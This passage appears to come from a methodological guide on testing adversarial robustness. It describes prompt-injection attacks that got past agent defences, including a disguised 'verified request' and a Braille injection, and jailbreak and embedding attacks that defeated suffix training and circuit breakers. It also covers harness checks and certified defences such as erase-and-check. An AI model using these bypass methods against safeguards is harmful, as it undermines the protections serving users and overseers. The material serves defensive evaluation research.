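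They then tested the Sanitizer on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with an attack in three stages, each used only on the cases that the earlier ones had failed to break:

1. The benchmark's fixed attack.
2. Seven fixed templates that disguise the injection as a harmless note or trusted information, sometimes next to an obvious decoy.
3. A language model that rewrites the injection for ten rounds, using a description of the defence and feedback from each attempt.

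For comparison, they ran the same attack against PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injections. The table shows the share of cases in which the attack has succeeded so far.

| Defence | After the fixed attack | After the templates | After the rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 30.0% |

All three stages put their text in the tool output, so the increases can't be explained by the attacker controlling a larger part of the input. PromptArmor failed mostly because of the templates, which involve no search. A benchmark with different fixed wording would have exposed PromptArmor's weakness, but the Sanitizer's rate more than doubled once the attack could adapt.

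In one successful attack, the Sanitizer removed an obvious decoy but kept a second instruction because it was labelled as a verified request from the user. In another example, Bhagwatkar and colleagues wrote an injection in Braille. The Sanitizer identified the Braille as possibly dangerous, but translated it into English and passed the instruction on to the agent.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues see the 30% as a sign that breaking the Sanitizer takes a much more capable attacker. But ten rounds of rewriting is a short search compared with the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed, so a longer one might well succeed more often on these tasks. However, the rate could be lower on AgentDojo's other three groups of tasks, because the Slack tasks are the most vulnerable of the four for GPT-4o without a defence.

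Researchers had already made this mistake with image patches. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues broke two defences that processed an image to weaken any patch before it reached the classifier. One was the smoothing method described earlier. The other masked dense clusters of pixels that strongly influenced the classifier's output. The attacker needed a search that took the defence into account but did not need a larger patch.

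For images, such a search is often a standard gradient method with a small adjustment. Nasr and colleagues think gradient methods are still unreliable for language models, because the attacker must choose whole tokens and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. They generally recommend searches that work directly with text. If a single run of the gradient method GCG fails against a new defence, that is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than when a good gradient attack fails against an image classifier.

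### Checking the access

The tester should check the harness before spending much on the search, since an error there can make every later result misleading. The log of the model's exact input, which the tester already has from tracing the region, makes four checks possible:

1. **Find the attacker's text in the final input.** In a sample of attacked cases, count the copies, note which role the text appears in and make sure that the software has not cut it short. Also record how often the text never reaches the model, for example because the agent doesn't open the email. If an attack succeeds in 10% of all cases but the agent reads the text in only 60%, the success rate among those that read it is about 17%.
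2. **Compare the attacked input with a clean one.** Run the same case without the attacker's text and compare the two inputs at the first call where the text appears. Everything outside the region should be identical, including the user's request, the list of tools and the agent's plan. If the agent's behaviour is partly random, replay its earlier steps from the clean run. In later calls the inputs may differ because the agent has reacted to the attack, but the system prompt and the tools on offer should still match.
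3. **Plant harmless text.** Put an ordinary sentence in the region and count how often the test reports a success. The rate should be close to zero. If it isn't, the agent is doing what the attacker wants for some other reason, or the scoring is wrong.
4. **Attack a system with no defence.** If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended system is not evidence that the defence works.

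Step 1 would have revealed the extra copies in Agent Security Bench. The comparison in step 2 would have revealed the attacker's tool in the agent's plan and the missing amount on the bill.

### Checking the search

The tester can check whether the search ran long enough by recording how many queries each case took to break and plotting the share of broken cases against the number of queries. If the curve is still rising at the end, the query budget was too small. A reasonable rule is to keep doubling the budget until two doublings in a row each raise the share by less than, say, two percentage points.

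A flat curve shows only that this search has stopped finding successes. The evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. They also gave human attackers 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of these, while at least one person succeeded on every one. Once the curve is flat, the tester should therefore restart the search from new starting points, and then try a different kind of search. Nasr and colleagues suspect that several independent runs would have helped more than additional steps in the same run.

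The number of queries to the target can also understate the effort behind an attack. Hou and colleagues' attack makes only one attempt per test case, but it first learns general strategies from 1,600 other cases. On Agent Security Bench, its average success rates against three models were 57% to 80%, higher than those of two methods that could make five attempts per case. These results are from single runs and share the harness's problems, but they show why a budget should include preparation. A limit of one attempt is realistic for an attacker who sends a single email, as long as the test allows practice beforehand.

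Human attackers are most useful once the automated searches have stopped improving. They should control the same part of the input as the automated attack, or the comparison will confuse differences in skill with differences in access. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers which defences are in place, although participants in their own contest didn't know whether there was a defence. For researchers with a small budget, they suggest that a defence's designers spend some time trying to break it, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

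One skilled person can't replace a large group. Only three people in the contest tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the automated search, and the other two did worse than the search. All participants together succeeded on 100%, with up to several hundred people attempting each combination.

The tester also has to decide whether to count successful attempts or broken cases. In the contest's challenge with GPT-5 Mini and Spotlighting, fewer than 1% of the submitted texts succeeded. That figure includes beginners' attempts and repeated submissions, so it is a poor measure of whether a determined attacker would eventually succeed. To measure that, the tester should count a case as broken if anyone broke it, and report how many people tried and how many attempts they made.

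## Testing attackers with more access and reading the difference

Suppose a developer claims that short suffixes rarely jailbreak its chatbot, and a tester jailbreaks it by rewording the whole request. By the standard of Carlini and colleagues, the tester has not broken the defence, because the attack is outside the developer's stated threat model.

The objection is right about what the test refutes, but the tester can still learn what the claim depends on. If attacks succeed on 2% of requests when the attacker can only add a suffix, and on 75% when the attacker can reword the request, the 2% rate holds only as long as nobody rewords the request, which any user of an ordinary chatbot can do. If the rate stays at 2% after a thorough search of possible rewordings, the wording probably matters much less.

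Carlini and colleagues also argue for testing attackers stronger than any real one, because some failures are too rare to find by chance. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A deliberate search may find one, and if even a powerful attacker can't, the system is unlikely to fail by accident.

### Widening the access one step at a time

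A tester who goes straight from the stated region to full access may learn that a claim depends on something outside the region, but not what. For a jailbreak test that begins with a 20-token suffix, a useful order is:

| Test | What the attacker can change | What a rise in success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated region | The 20 tokens at the end | – |
| 2. Any position | 20 tokens anywhere in the user turn | The claim depends on where the string goes |
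| 3. Whole turn | Every word the user types | It depends on the wording or length of the message |
| 4. Whole context | Also the system prompt, earlier turns, tool results and the start of the reply | It depends on whatever protects those parts |
| 5. Continuous input embeddings | The numbers that the model computes from the text | It depends on the attacker having to use real text |

The model, the requests and the judge should stay the same throughout. Each search should also try the best inputs from the previous one. Test 4 combines parts that different people control, so it is best to add them separately, for example the start of the reply first and the system prompt last.

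This order suits jailbreaks because the goal keeps its meaning at every step. However the attacker rewords the forbidden request, the judge can compare the reply with the original. With prompt injection, too much access can make the goal meaningless. For example, if the attacker writes the user's request and asks the assistant to forward a private message, an assistant that forwards it has obeyed its user. For hostile emails, the tester can instead widen the attacker's access from one paragraph to the whole email, then to several emails, and then to every tool result, without letting the attacker change the user's request.

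### Suffix-trained models under whole-prompt attacks

An early example of a large gap between the first and third tests comes from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that compared many attacks on many models. *HarmBench* also trained a model called R2D2 to resist GCG, using a persistent pool of 180 attack prompts. Each of the 500 training rounds improved eight of these prompts with five GCG steps against the current model, then trained the model to make the attack's target reply less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. R2D2 also received ordinary chat training to keep it useful.

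The closest comparison is Zephyr 7B, which has a similar origin but no training against GCG. The PAIR and TAP attacks use a second language model to repeatedly rewrite the prompt based on the target's replies. The table's last row gives the highest rate among all the attacks on that model.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain request | 65.8% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
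| GCG suffix | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |
| Highest of all attacks | 75.0% | 60.8% | 32.5% |

The training nearly eliminated successful GCG suffixes but lowered TAP's success rate by only about 6 percentage points. A buyer who saw only the GCG results would choose R2D2 over Llama 2, but the highest attack success rate against R2D2 is almost twice the highest against Llama 2. *HarmBench* notes that the training helped less against attacks unlike GCG and suggests training against several kinds at once.

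R2D2 also complied more often with the plain request (14.2%) than with the same request plus a GCG suffix (5.5%). It may have learned to refuse requests containing strings that look like GCG's output. An attacker who may add "at most 20 tokens" can also add none, so their success rate is at least 14.2%. Most of the difference comes from requests that include supporting material, such as a document the model has to use. R2D2 complied with 48% of these without a suffix and 21% with one.

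*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) also tested R2D2 and found a similar pattern, with success rates of 7.8% for GCG and 59.9% for PAIR. Prefill, which belongs to the fourth test, succeeded 46.9% of the time.

More recent models show the same kind of gap. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran three attacks of up to ten steps each on 200 requests from the same benchmark. The attacks were GCG with a 20-token suffix, PAIR, and one that picked from eight fixed templates that disguise or reframe the request. The table shows five of the models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The last column gives the highest of the three rates, a figure the paper does not report separately.

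| Model | GCG suffix | PAIR | Templates | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, first stage of chat training | 31% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final stage | 54% | 79% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 97% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 98% | 86% | 98% |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% | 83% |

SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with additional safety training. It looks much less safe than the original in the suffix test, at 67% against 36%, but safer under PAIR. Its maximum is also lower. A developer who tested only suffixes might have concluded that the safety training made the model less safe.

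An attacker who can try all three methods on each request would break between 83% and 100% of the requests to SafeRL.

The gap between suffixes and whole prompts reflects differences in both access and search. Ten GCG steps with 128 candidates each give 1,280 candidates, about 0.5% of the number in the original GCG experiments. A longer search would probably find more suffixes that work. In the *HarmBench* experiments, each GCG case took about 20 minutes of GPU time instead of one to three, and GCG did better than PAIR on Llama 2.

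But a lack of computation does not explain why the suffix attack did worse. To break half of the requests to the final Tulu 3 model, GCG needed about seven times as much computation as PAIR and about twenty times as much as the templates, so rewording took less computation for an attacker who can write the whole prompt. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that tests should report computation along with the success rate, since an attack that takes ten times as much may not be worth it to a real attacker.

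### Attacks on the input embeddings

A language model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is often several thousand entries long. An attacker who types text can only choose embeddings from this table. In a *soft prompt* attack, the attacker sets the numbers directly, so the model can receive inputs that don't correspond to any text.

This gives the attacker a much larger set of allowed inputs, because each position can take any value instead of one from a fixed list. It also makes the search easier, because the attacker can adjust those values gradually by following the gradient, whereas with GCG the attacker has to guess which whole-token swaps will help.

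Users can't send such an input through a chat window. Someone who runs their own copy of a model can supply one, but they could also edit the model's parameters. For a hosted product, the test therefore deliberately gives the attacker more access than a real user has. If the attack fails despite a strong search, text attacks of the same length are unlikely to do much better. If it succeeds, there may still be no text that has the same effect.

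In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built Mancelle-3B, a language model with a separate channel for signals about what its text should contain. The model reads this channel as it writes, but the text can't write back into the channel. Their robustness claim covers an attacker who controls text in the prompt but has no direct access to the channel.

The researchers first steered a model to bring a concept into its replies. To remove the concept, the attacker then added a suffix to the user's instruction, and a judge scored how much of the concept remained. The researchers compared Mancelle-3B with two versions of Pythia, a model of similar size, which they had trained to follow a concept described in the prompt. The table shows how much of the original concept score remained, averaged over 50 concepts. The ranges cover two ways of steering Mancelle-3B and the two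 versions of Pythia.

| Attack | Mancelle-3B | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Text suffix, improved by a language model | 88–92% | 73–85% |
| Soft prompt made of mixtures of real tokens | 91–92% | 33–42% |
| Soft prompt with any values | 81% | 33–42% |

With text suffixes, the better version of Pythia looked almost as robust as Mancelle-3B, but the soft prompts revealed a large difference. Castillo and colleagues had already found signs of this difference with a stronger text attack. They trained a model by reinforcement learning to write the suffixes, and it removed 21 of 47 concepts from one version of Pythia and 11 of 33 from the other, but at most 2 of 37 from Mancelle-3B.

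Castillo and colleagues describe the soft prompt as an upper bound for text attacks. That would follow if the soft prompt had at least as many positions as the text and the search always found the best values. But their soft prompts had only four positions, while the trained attacker wrote 64-token suffixes. Four free positions include every four-token suffix but not every 64-token one, so some longer text might remove more than the soft prompts did. A tester can avoid this problem by giving the soft prompt as many positions as the longest text attack.

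The meaning of "input embeddings" also depends on the model. For each token, Mancelle-3B looks up additional vectors, called value embeddings, that go directly into 14 of its layers. In the main test, the researchers estimated these from the ordinary embeddings. When they let the attack set the value embeddings too, it removed most of the steering. The Pythia models have no value embeddings, so an attack on them can't have this extra access. The tester should list exactly which vectors the attack can set.

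Researchers disagreed about embedding attacks in 2024. Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed *circuit breakers*, a training method that redirects a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text, so that the text breaks off or becomes nonsense. Circuit breakers lowered the success rate of their embedding attack from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3 8B and from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral 7B. They called this attacker "unrealistically strong", which made the low rates look impressive.

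Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the test with three changes to the attack. They used a different optimisation method, started from an ordinary English instruction instead of a row of x's, and generated 20 replies per request during the search, counting the attack as successful if any reply was harmful.

| Embedding attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
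|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimisation method and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The attacker could already set the embeddings freely in the original test, so none of the increase comes from wider access. The first two changes improved the search without adding attempts, and the third gave the attacker more attempts.

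The original results hinted that the search was weak. On Mistral with circuit breakers, PAIR succeeded 23.3% of the time, more often than the embedding attack, although PAIR could only write text and couldn't see inside the model. The same happened with R2D2, where the embedding attack reached 46.3% and PAIR reached 59.9%. These results aren't contradictory, because PAIR can write longer inputs, but a tester who sees them should check the embedding attack.

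This retest broke a claim in the sense that Carlini and colleagues use, because Zou, Phan and colleagues had presented robustness to embedding attacks as one of their results. It did not refute their 2.5% rate for GCG suffixes on Llama 3. The improved attack also succeeded 100% of the time on three models without circuit breakers, so it can't show whether circuit breakers help against text attacks. Schwinn and Geisler recommend the attack as a sanity check. If a model appears to withstand unlimited changes to its embeddings, the tester should first suspect that the attack is faulty.

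### When the wider attack is the weaker test

An attack that ignores the limits on real attackers is often much faster to run, so a developer may hope that it can replace the realistic one. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested this idea for training. They trained classifiers on examples from unrealistic attacks and then measured accuracy under realistic ones. They studied three tasks:

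- *Text classification*. The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms. The unrealistic one changed single characters, as in "pKorly" for "poorly".
- *Botnet detection*, which means recognising network traffic from hijacked computers. The classifier reads *features*, which are numbers computed from the traffic. The realistic attack kept these consistent with each other, so that total bytes still equalled the number of connections times the bytes per connection. The unrealistic attack ignored such rules.
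- *Malware detection*. The realistic attack altered a malicious Windows program and ran it to check that it still worked. Three unrealistic attacks changed only the numbers that the classifier computes from the program file. One of them respected some known rules about these numbers, but couldn't guarantee that a matching program existed.

The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack on all seven datasets.

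| Dataset | No training against attacks | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text: news topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet: Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 75.4–76.8% | 95.2% |

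Training on unrealistic attacks gave full protection against botnets, partial protection for text and none against malware. Realism alone can't explain these differences, because none of the unrealistic botnet examples could have been real traffic. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the realistic and unrealistic attacks in each domain changed the classifier's input. For botnets, both attacks pushed the features in nearly the same direction and changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent through a port that botnets often use. For text, the directions were also similar, but the realistic examples were more varied.

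For malware, the directions were much less alike, and the changes differed greatly in size. The unrealistic attacks moved a program's features 1% to 2% of the distance to the nearest harmless program. The realistic attack moved them 42 times that distance on average. However, the reported spread looks misprinted, and a few extreme programs may account for much of the average. Generating 6,000 unrealistic examples instead of 1,500 made no difference.

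This result shows that more access doesn't always make a test stricter. The simplest of the unrealistic malware attacks could change all but 141 of the 24,222 features, far more than the realistic attack usually changed, but it stayed close to the original program. The realistic attack changed fewer features by much larger amounts, so its examples lay outside the range the unrealistic attack covered, and the inclusion argument doesn't apply to attackers like these.

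The experiment also measured training rather than testing. Training on an attack uses only the examples that the search produced, so training with a larger allowed set may not protect a model against every attack in that set. A tester should still run the realistic attack on the stated region after a wider attack has failed. The realistic attack may be slow, at about 45 seconds per malware example compared with 0.002 seconds for the fastest unrealistic attack, but the fast attacks were no substitute for it in this experiment.

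### Reading the two results together

Suppose a tester attacks a chatbot with 200 forbidden requests, first controlling only a suffix and then the whole user turn. The suffix attack succeeds on 4 requests and the whole-turn attack on 150. The table compares this result with three others that the tester could have obtained.

| Suffix | Whole turn | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
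| 4 (2%) | 6 (3%) | The model resists both attackers, or both searches are weak | Run both attacks on an undefended model, then try another kind of search |
| 4 (2%) | 150 (75%) | The limit on access matters, or the suffix search is weak | Look for suffixes that the first search missed |
| 150 (75%) | 4 (2%) | The whole-turn search is weak, because it could have used the 150 successful suffixes | Count those successes for the whole-turn attacker too, and repair the search |
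| 150 (75%) | 160 (80%) | A suffix is enough to break the model | Fix this weakness before studying wider access |

The first row is the easiest to overinterpret. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a mathematical study of paraphrase attacks, points out that a failed search shows robustness only against the candidates it tried, unless separate evidence shows that those candidates cover the possible attacks. Two failed searches that use the same method may have missed the same weakness, so the second adds less evidence than it seems to.

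In the invented test, the attack succeeds on 4 requests when the attacker controls only the suffix and on 150 when the attacker controls the whole turn. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are about 0.5% to 5% and 68% to 81%, so the choice of requests can't explain the gap.

The tester can check whether the suffix search was weak by reusing the 150 successful prompts, restoring the original request in each and keeping only the last 20 tokens of the attack. This takes 150 more queries, which count towards the suffix attacker's budget. Suppose 20 of these shortened attacks still work, including two on requests that the suffix search had already broken. The suffix attacker then breaks at least 22 of the 200 requests, or 11%, and the original rate of 2% was low mostly because the search was weak.

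If none of the shortened attacks work, the freedom to reword the request probably matters, but the tester can't be sure because the whole-turn search wasn't designed to find endings that work alone. A better check is to rerun the same search method on only the suffix, with the same number of attempts. If it still breaks only about four requests, the difference is more likely to come from access.

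The second test, which allows 20 tokens anywhere in the turn, can then narrow down the cause. If the attacker succeeds on 10 requests, the position of the string explains little of the gap, and most of the other 140 successes probably depend on rewording the request or writing a longer message. If the attacker succeeds on 120, the model is mainly vulnerable to short strings in places the suffix test didn't try.

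## Guarantees that hold for a limited region

When the attacker controls only a small part of the input, a defender can sometimes prove that no attack works, which a failed search for attacks can't do. For example, an attacker who adds one sticker to a picture leaves most of it unchanged, so the defender can cover the sticker, or take a vote across parts of the picture so that the unchanged parts outnumber the altered ones. Both defenses rely on unchanged parts of the input, so they don't work against an attacker who can change all of it.

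Papers on these defences report two figures. *Clean accuracy* is the share of test cases the system gets right when nobody attacks it. *Certified accuracy* is the share it both gets right and has a certificate for, so this figure is a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

### Voting over vertical bands

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, run a classifier separately on each narrow vertical band of an image, with everything else blanked out. The final prediction is the label chosen for the most bands. An image 32 pixels wide with bands 4 pixels wide has 32 bands, one starting at each column. Bands that run off the right edge continue on the left.

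A patch *m* pixels wide overlaps *m* + *s* − 1 bands of width *s*, so a 5-pixel patch overlaps 8 of the 32. Suppose the right label wins the vote on the original image by 26 to 6:

1. The patch can't affect the other 24 bands, which see exactly the same pixels as before.
2. In the worst case, all 8 affected bands had voted for the right label and now vote for the runner-up. The right label loses 8 votes and the runner-up gains 8, so the lead shrinks by 16.
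3. The lead was 20, so the right label still wins by 18 to 14, whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is.

In general, with *n*(*c*) as the number of votes for label *c*, the certificate for *c* requires this for every other label *c′*:

*n*(*c*) ≥ *n*(*c′*) + 2(*m* + *s* − 1)

The lead must be one vote larger if *c′* would win a tie. Levine and Feizi also allow a band to abstain or vote for several labels, and the rule still holds.

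Two 5-pixel patches can affect 16 bands and shrink the lead by 32. The 26 to 6 result could then become 10 to 22, so the certificate doesn't cover them. Even a unanimous vote could end in a 16 to 16 tie, so with 32 bands the rule can certify an image against two such patches only if the vote is unanimous and the winning label also wins every tie.

The proof works by counting columns, so it covers any change within five neighbouring columns, such as a stripe 5 pixels wide from top to bottom or several patches stacked above each other. It does not cover a horizontal line one pixel high across the whole picture, because the line touches all 32 bands. The line has only 32 pixels and the stripe has 160, so the number of changed pixels alone doesn't determine whether the certificate applies.

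The proof can also give a stronger guarantee because the attacker's pixels are next to each other. Levine and Feizi give the example of a 3-by-3 patch on an 8-by-8 image. If the classifier uses four randomly chosen pixels, there is a 46% chance that at least one is in the patch. If it uses a randomly placed 2-by-2 block instead, the chance is 25%, because 16 of the 64 possible blocks overlap the patch. An attacker who could scatter the nine pixels could alter 36 of the 64 blocks.

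On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 images in ten classes, the method had a clean accuracy of 83.8% and a certified accuracy of 57.6% against a 5-by-5 patch. On ImageNet, which has larger images and 1,000 classes, clean accuracy was 44.6% and certified accuracy against a 42-by-42 patch was 13.9%. Clean accuracy was lower on ImageNet because it is hard to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of object from a narrow strip.

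An attacker who changes every pixel slightly reaches all the bands, so the method gives no guarantee against this attack. Levine and Feizi also tested it, and their classifier did somewhat worse than one with no defence.

### Masking the patch twice

PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, masks only one or two squares of the image at a time, so it can use an ordinary classifier. The defender estimates the largest patch an attacker might use, then chooses a set of masks so that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is. For a 32-by-32-pixel patch, which takes up about 2% of a 224-by-224 image, the paper's formula gives 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels.

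PatchCleanser then works as follows:

1. It applies each mask separately and classifies the 36 masked images. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each masked image with a minority label and adds each of the 36 masks as a second mask. If all 36 new labels agree with the minority label, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label from the first round.

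The certificate requires the classifier to label the original image correctly under every pair of masks. An attack then can't produce a wrong answer at any of the three steps. One first-round mask hides the whole patch and gives the right label, so the 36 labels can't all be the same wrong one. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and gives the right label. If the right label is in the minority, it passes, because the mask that hides the patch leaves only unaltered pixels for the second round, so PatchCleanser never reaches step 3 with a wrong majority.

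With a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The same classifier without the defence had 84.8% clean accuracy, so the defence lowered it by less than one percentage point. The larger drawback is speed, as the defence took about 0.67 seconds per image. A version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%.

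The proof fails if the patch is even one pixel larger than the estimated size. Along each side of the image, the first mask in this example covers pixels 0 to 63 and the second covers pixels 33 to 96. A 33-pixel patch on pixels 32 to 64 extends one pixel beyond each mask. PatchCleanser might still give the right answer, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Overestimating the size is safer, since it barely affects clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy only gradually.

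The defender can extend the proof to other shapes or to two patches by using a larger set of masks. Xiang and colleagues did this for 500 ImageNet images.

| What the attacker may place on the image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square of 1% of the pixels | 68.2% |
| One rectangle of any shape, up to 1% | 49.8% |
| One square of 2% | 63.2% |
| Two squares of 1% each | 45.8% |

Two small squares are harder to defend against than one large square with the same total area, because the classifier must be right under every combination of four masks. These figures come from masks designed for each attacker, so a system with masks for one square has no guarantee against two.

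### Recent certified results for patches

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report 75.5% certified accuracy and 84.5% clean accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch. This appears to be the highest recent certified accuracy for a defence that always returns a label. CertMask needs only one round of masks, placed so that exactly *k* of them cover any possible patch. If the labels predicted for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly *k* times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

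This rule seems open to manipulation. Suppose there are 36 masks and *k* is 4. The four images in which a mask hides the patch get the right label, but the patch remains visible in the other 32. If it causes the same wrong label in 31 of those, the right label appears five times in total. No label appears exactly four times, so the majority rule returns the wrong one. Such a patch may be hard to make, but a certificate has to rule it out. Before relying on the 75.5%, it is worth checking how the proofs in the paper's supplementary material deal with this case.

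Until that is settled, PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure for comparison. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels, still described PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for single-label images.

Some high figures are for a weaker guarantee. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes *certified recovery*, which returns the right label despite the patch, from *certified detection*, which may only raise a warning. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 70.1% and 73.6% on ImageNet for a 2% patch with two types of classifier, but it is about detection, so these figures can't be compared directly with recovery figures. An attacker who can trigger a warning every time can stop a system that has nobody to handle warnings, such as a driverless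 car.

Certified accuracy also depends heavily on the images being classified. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena and Verma (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of German traffic signs with normally trained classifiers. A single mask can hide the small central symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. Training a classifier on images with pairs of masks raised certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%. The proof was unchanged, but the retrained classifier met the proof's condition far more often. A developer therefore can't assume that a certified accuracy measured on ImageNet will hold for a different product.

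The assumption of a single compact patch may also not hold for the product, an objection that *Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises to band voting. In medical images, for example, unwanted marks may be irregular, overlap or appear in several places.

### Certifying a picture that may already contain a patch

Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images with known labels. A system in use receives images that may already contain a patch, and its operator may want to know which answers to trust. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier masking defences can't establish that the answer for a successfully attacked image can be trusted, even if they recover the right label.

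When the true label is unknown, we can check whether the classifier gives the same label with no mask and under every pair of masks. Suppose the original picture would pass this check, but the patch makes the classifier mislabel the unmasked picture. One mask hides the patch completely, and under that mask the classifier gives the right label again. This label differs from the unmasked one, so the attacked picture fails the check.

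MRCert tests pictures under combinations of up to four masks to tell whether they contain a patch that changed the label. For a 16-pixel patch on ImageNet, it reports an "adversarial certified accuracy" of 35.1%, its measure of how often it can still certify the right label after an attack.

Band voting is a simpler way to certify a picture received in use. If the vote on that picture is 26 to 6, the original must have the same winner, because the two differ in at most 8 bands. But Zhou and colleagues point out that methods of this kind lose much more clean accuracy. Both kinds of certificate assume at most one patch, and they show only that the patch did not change the label, which may still be wrong if the classifier misclassified the original picture.

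### Erase-and-check for prompts

Kumar and colleagues apply a similar idea to text. Their method, *erase-and-check*, uses a *safety filter*, a separate model that judges whether a prompt is harmful. An added string might fool the filter, so the method also runs the filter on shortened versions of the prompt and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

The proof for suffixes of up to *d* tokens has three steps. Let *P* be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and let *α* be the attacker's suffix.

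1. The software checks the whole input, *P* + *α*, and then checks it again with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to *d*.
2. The suffix has at most *d* tokens, so one of these versions removes exactly the suffix and leaves *P*.
3. The filter flags *P*, so the software rejects the input.

The proof holds for any suffix within the limit, however the attacker found it. If the suffix is longer, every version still contains some of the attacker's tokens, and the filter may or may not flag those versions.

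The same argument works for the insertion and infusion sets as long as one of the shortened versions removes exactly the attacker's tokens. The software has to try removing every unbroken block of up to *d* tokens for an insertion, and every combination of up to *d* tokens for an infusion. The table shows how many versions the filter must check for an input of 100 tokens, including the full input.

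| What the attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Two blocks anywhere, each up to 20 tokens | More than a million |
| Up to 20 scattered tokens | More than 10²⁰ |

The second number is the sum of 100 blocks of one token, 99 blocks of two tokens and so on down to 81 blocks of 20 tokens, plus the full input. At a million checks per second, the checks in the last row would take more than ten million years. Kumar and colleagues tested infusions of at most six tokens, which already took 28 seconds per prompt.

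With Llama 2 as the filter, erase-and-check has a certified detection rate of 92% on the 520 harmful prompts of AdvBench. This is the rate at which the filter flags those prompts when nobody attacks them, since the proof guarantees that erase-and-check will also flag the attacked versions of any prompt the filter flags. A smaller filter, trained on other prompts from the same set, detected all 120 harmful prompts in its test. The certified rate is the same for suffixes, insertions and infusions of any length, so readers can't tell the size of the region from "92% certified" unless the claim also states the attack type and the token limit.

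A larger region requires more computation and leads to more rejected harmless prompts, since each extra check can raise a false alarm. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version accepted 97% of safe prompts. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts, independently, 21 checks would reject about 2% of safe prompts and 1,811 checks about 84%. Real errors are not independent, because the shortened versions resemble each other. The smaller filter still accepted 98.3% of safe prompts when it checked for inserted blocks of up to 30 tokens, perhaps because its training included shortened safe prompts. With Llama 2, Kumar and colleagues had to stop at blocks of 12 tokens because accuracy and speed dropped too far.

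The guarantee is still much better than relying on the filter alone, because GCG suffixes of 12 tokens reduced the smaller filter's detection rate to zero. Kumar and colleagues also propose faster methods that check only some of the shortened versions, but these have no certificate because they may skip the version that leaves *P*.

### Why rewording escapes the proof

Erase-and-check only removes tokens, so it can recover the original prompt only if the attacker did nothing but add tokens. Suppose the homework tutor's filter flags "Give me the finished answers to exercise 4". If a pupil adds ten random tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request. But no deletion recovers that request if the pupil rewords it as "Show what a perfect solution to exercise 4 would look like". The proof doesn't even cover replacing the word "finished", because deleting the new word doesn't restore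 the old one.

The filter may well flag the reworded request too, but the 92% figure does not guarantee that. A chatbot user controls the whole turn, so the certificate covers only a small part of what that user can do.

The proof also doesn't help against an attacker who plants text in an email, even though this attacker can only add text. It covers only harmful prompts that the filter flags before the attacker adds anything. In an indirect prompt injection, the user's request is harmless and the attacker's text causes the harm, so removing that text leaves nothing to flag. The filter might recognise the injection itself, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

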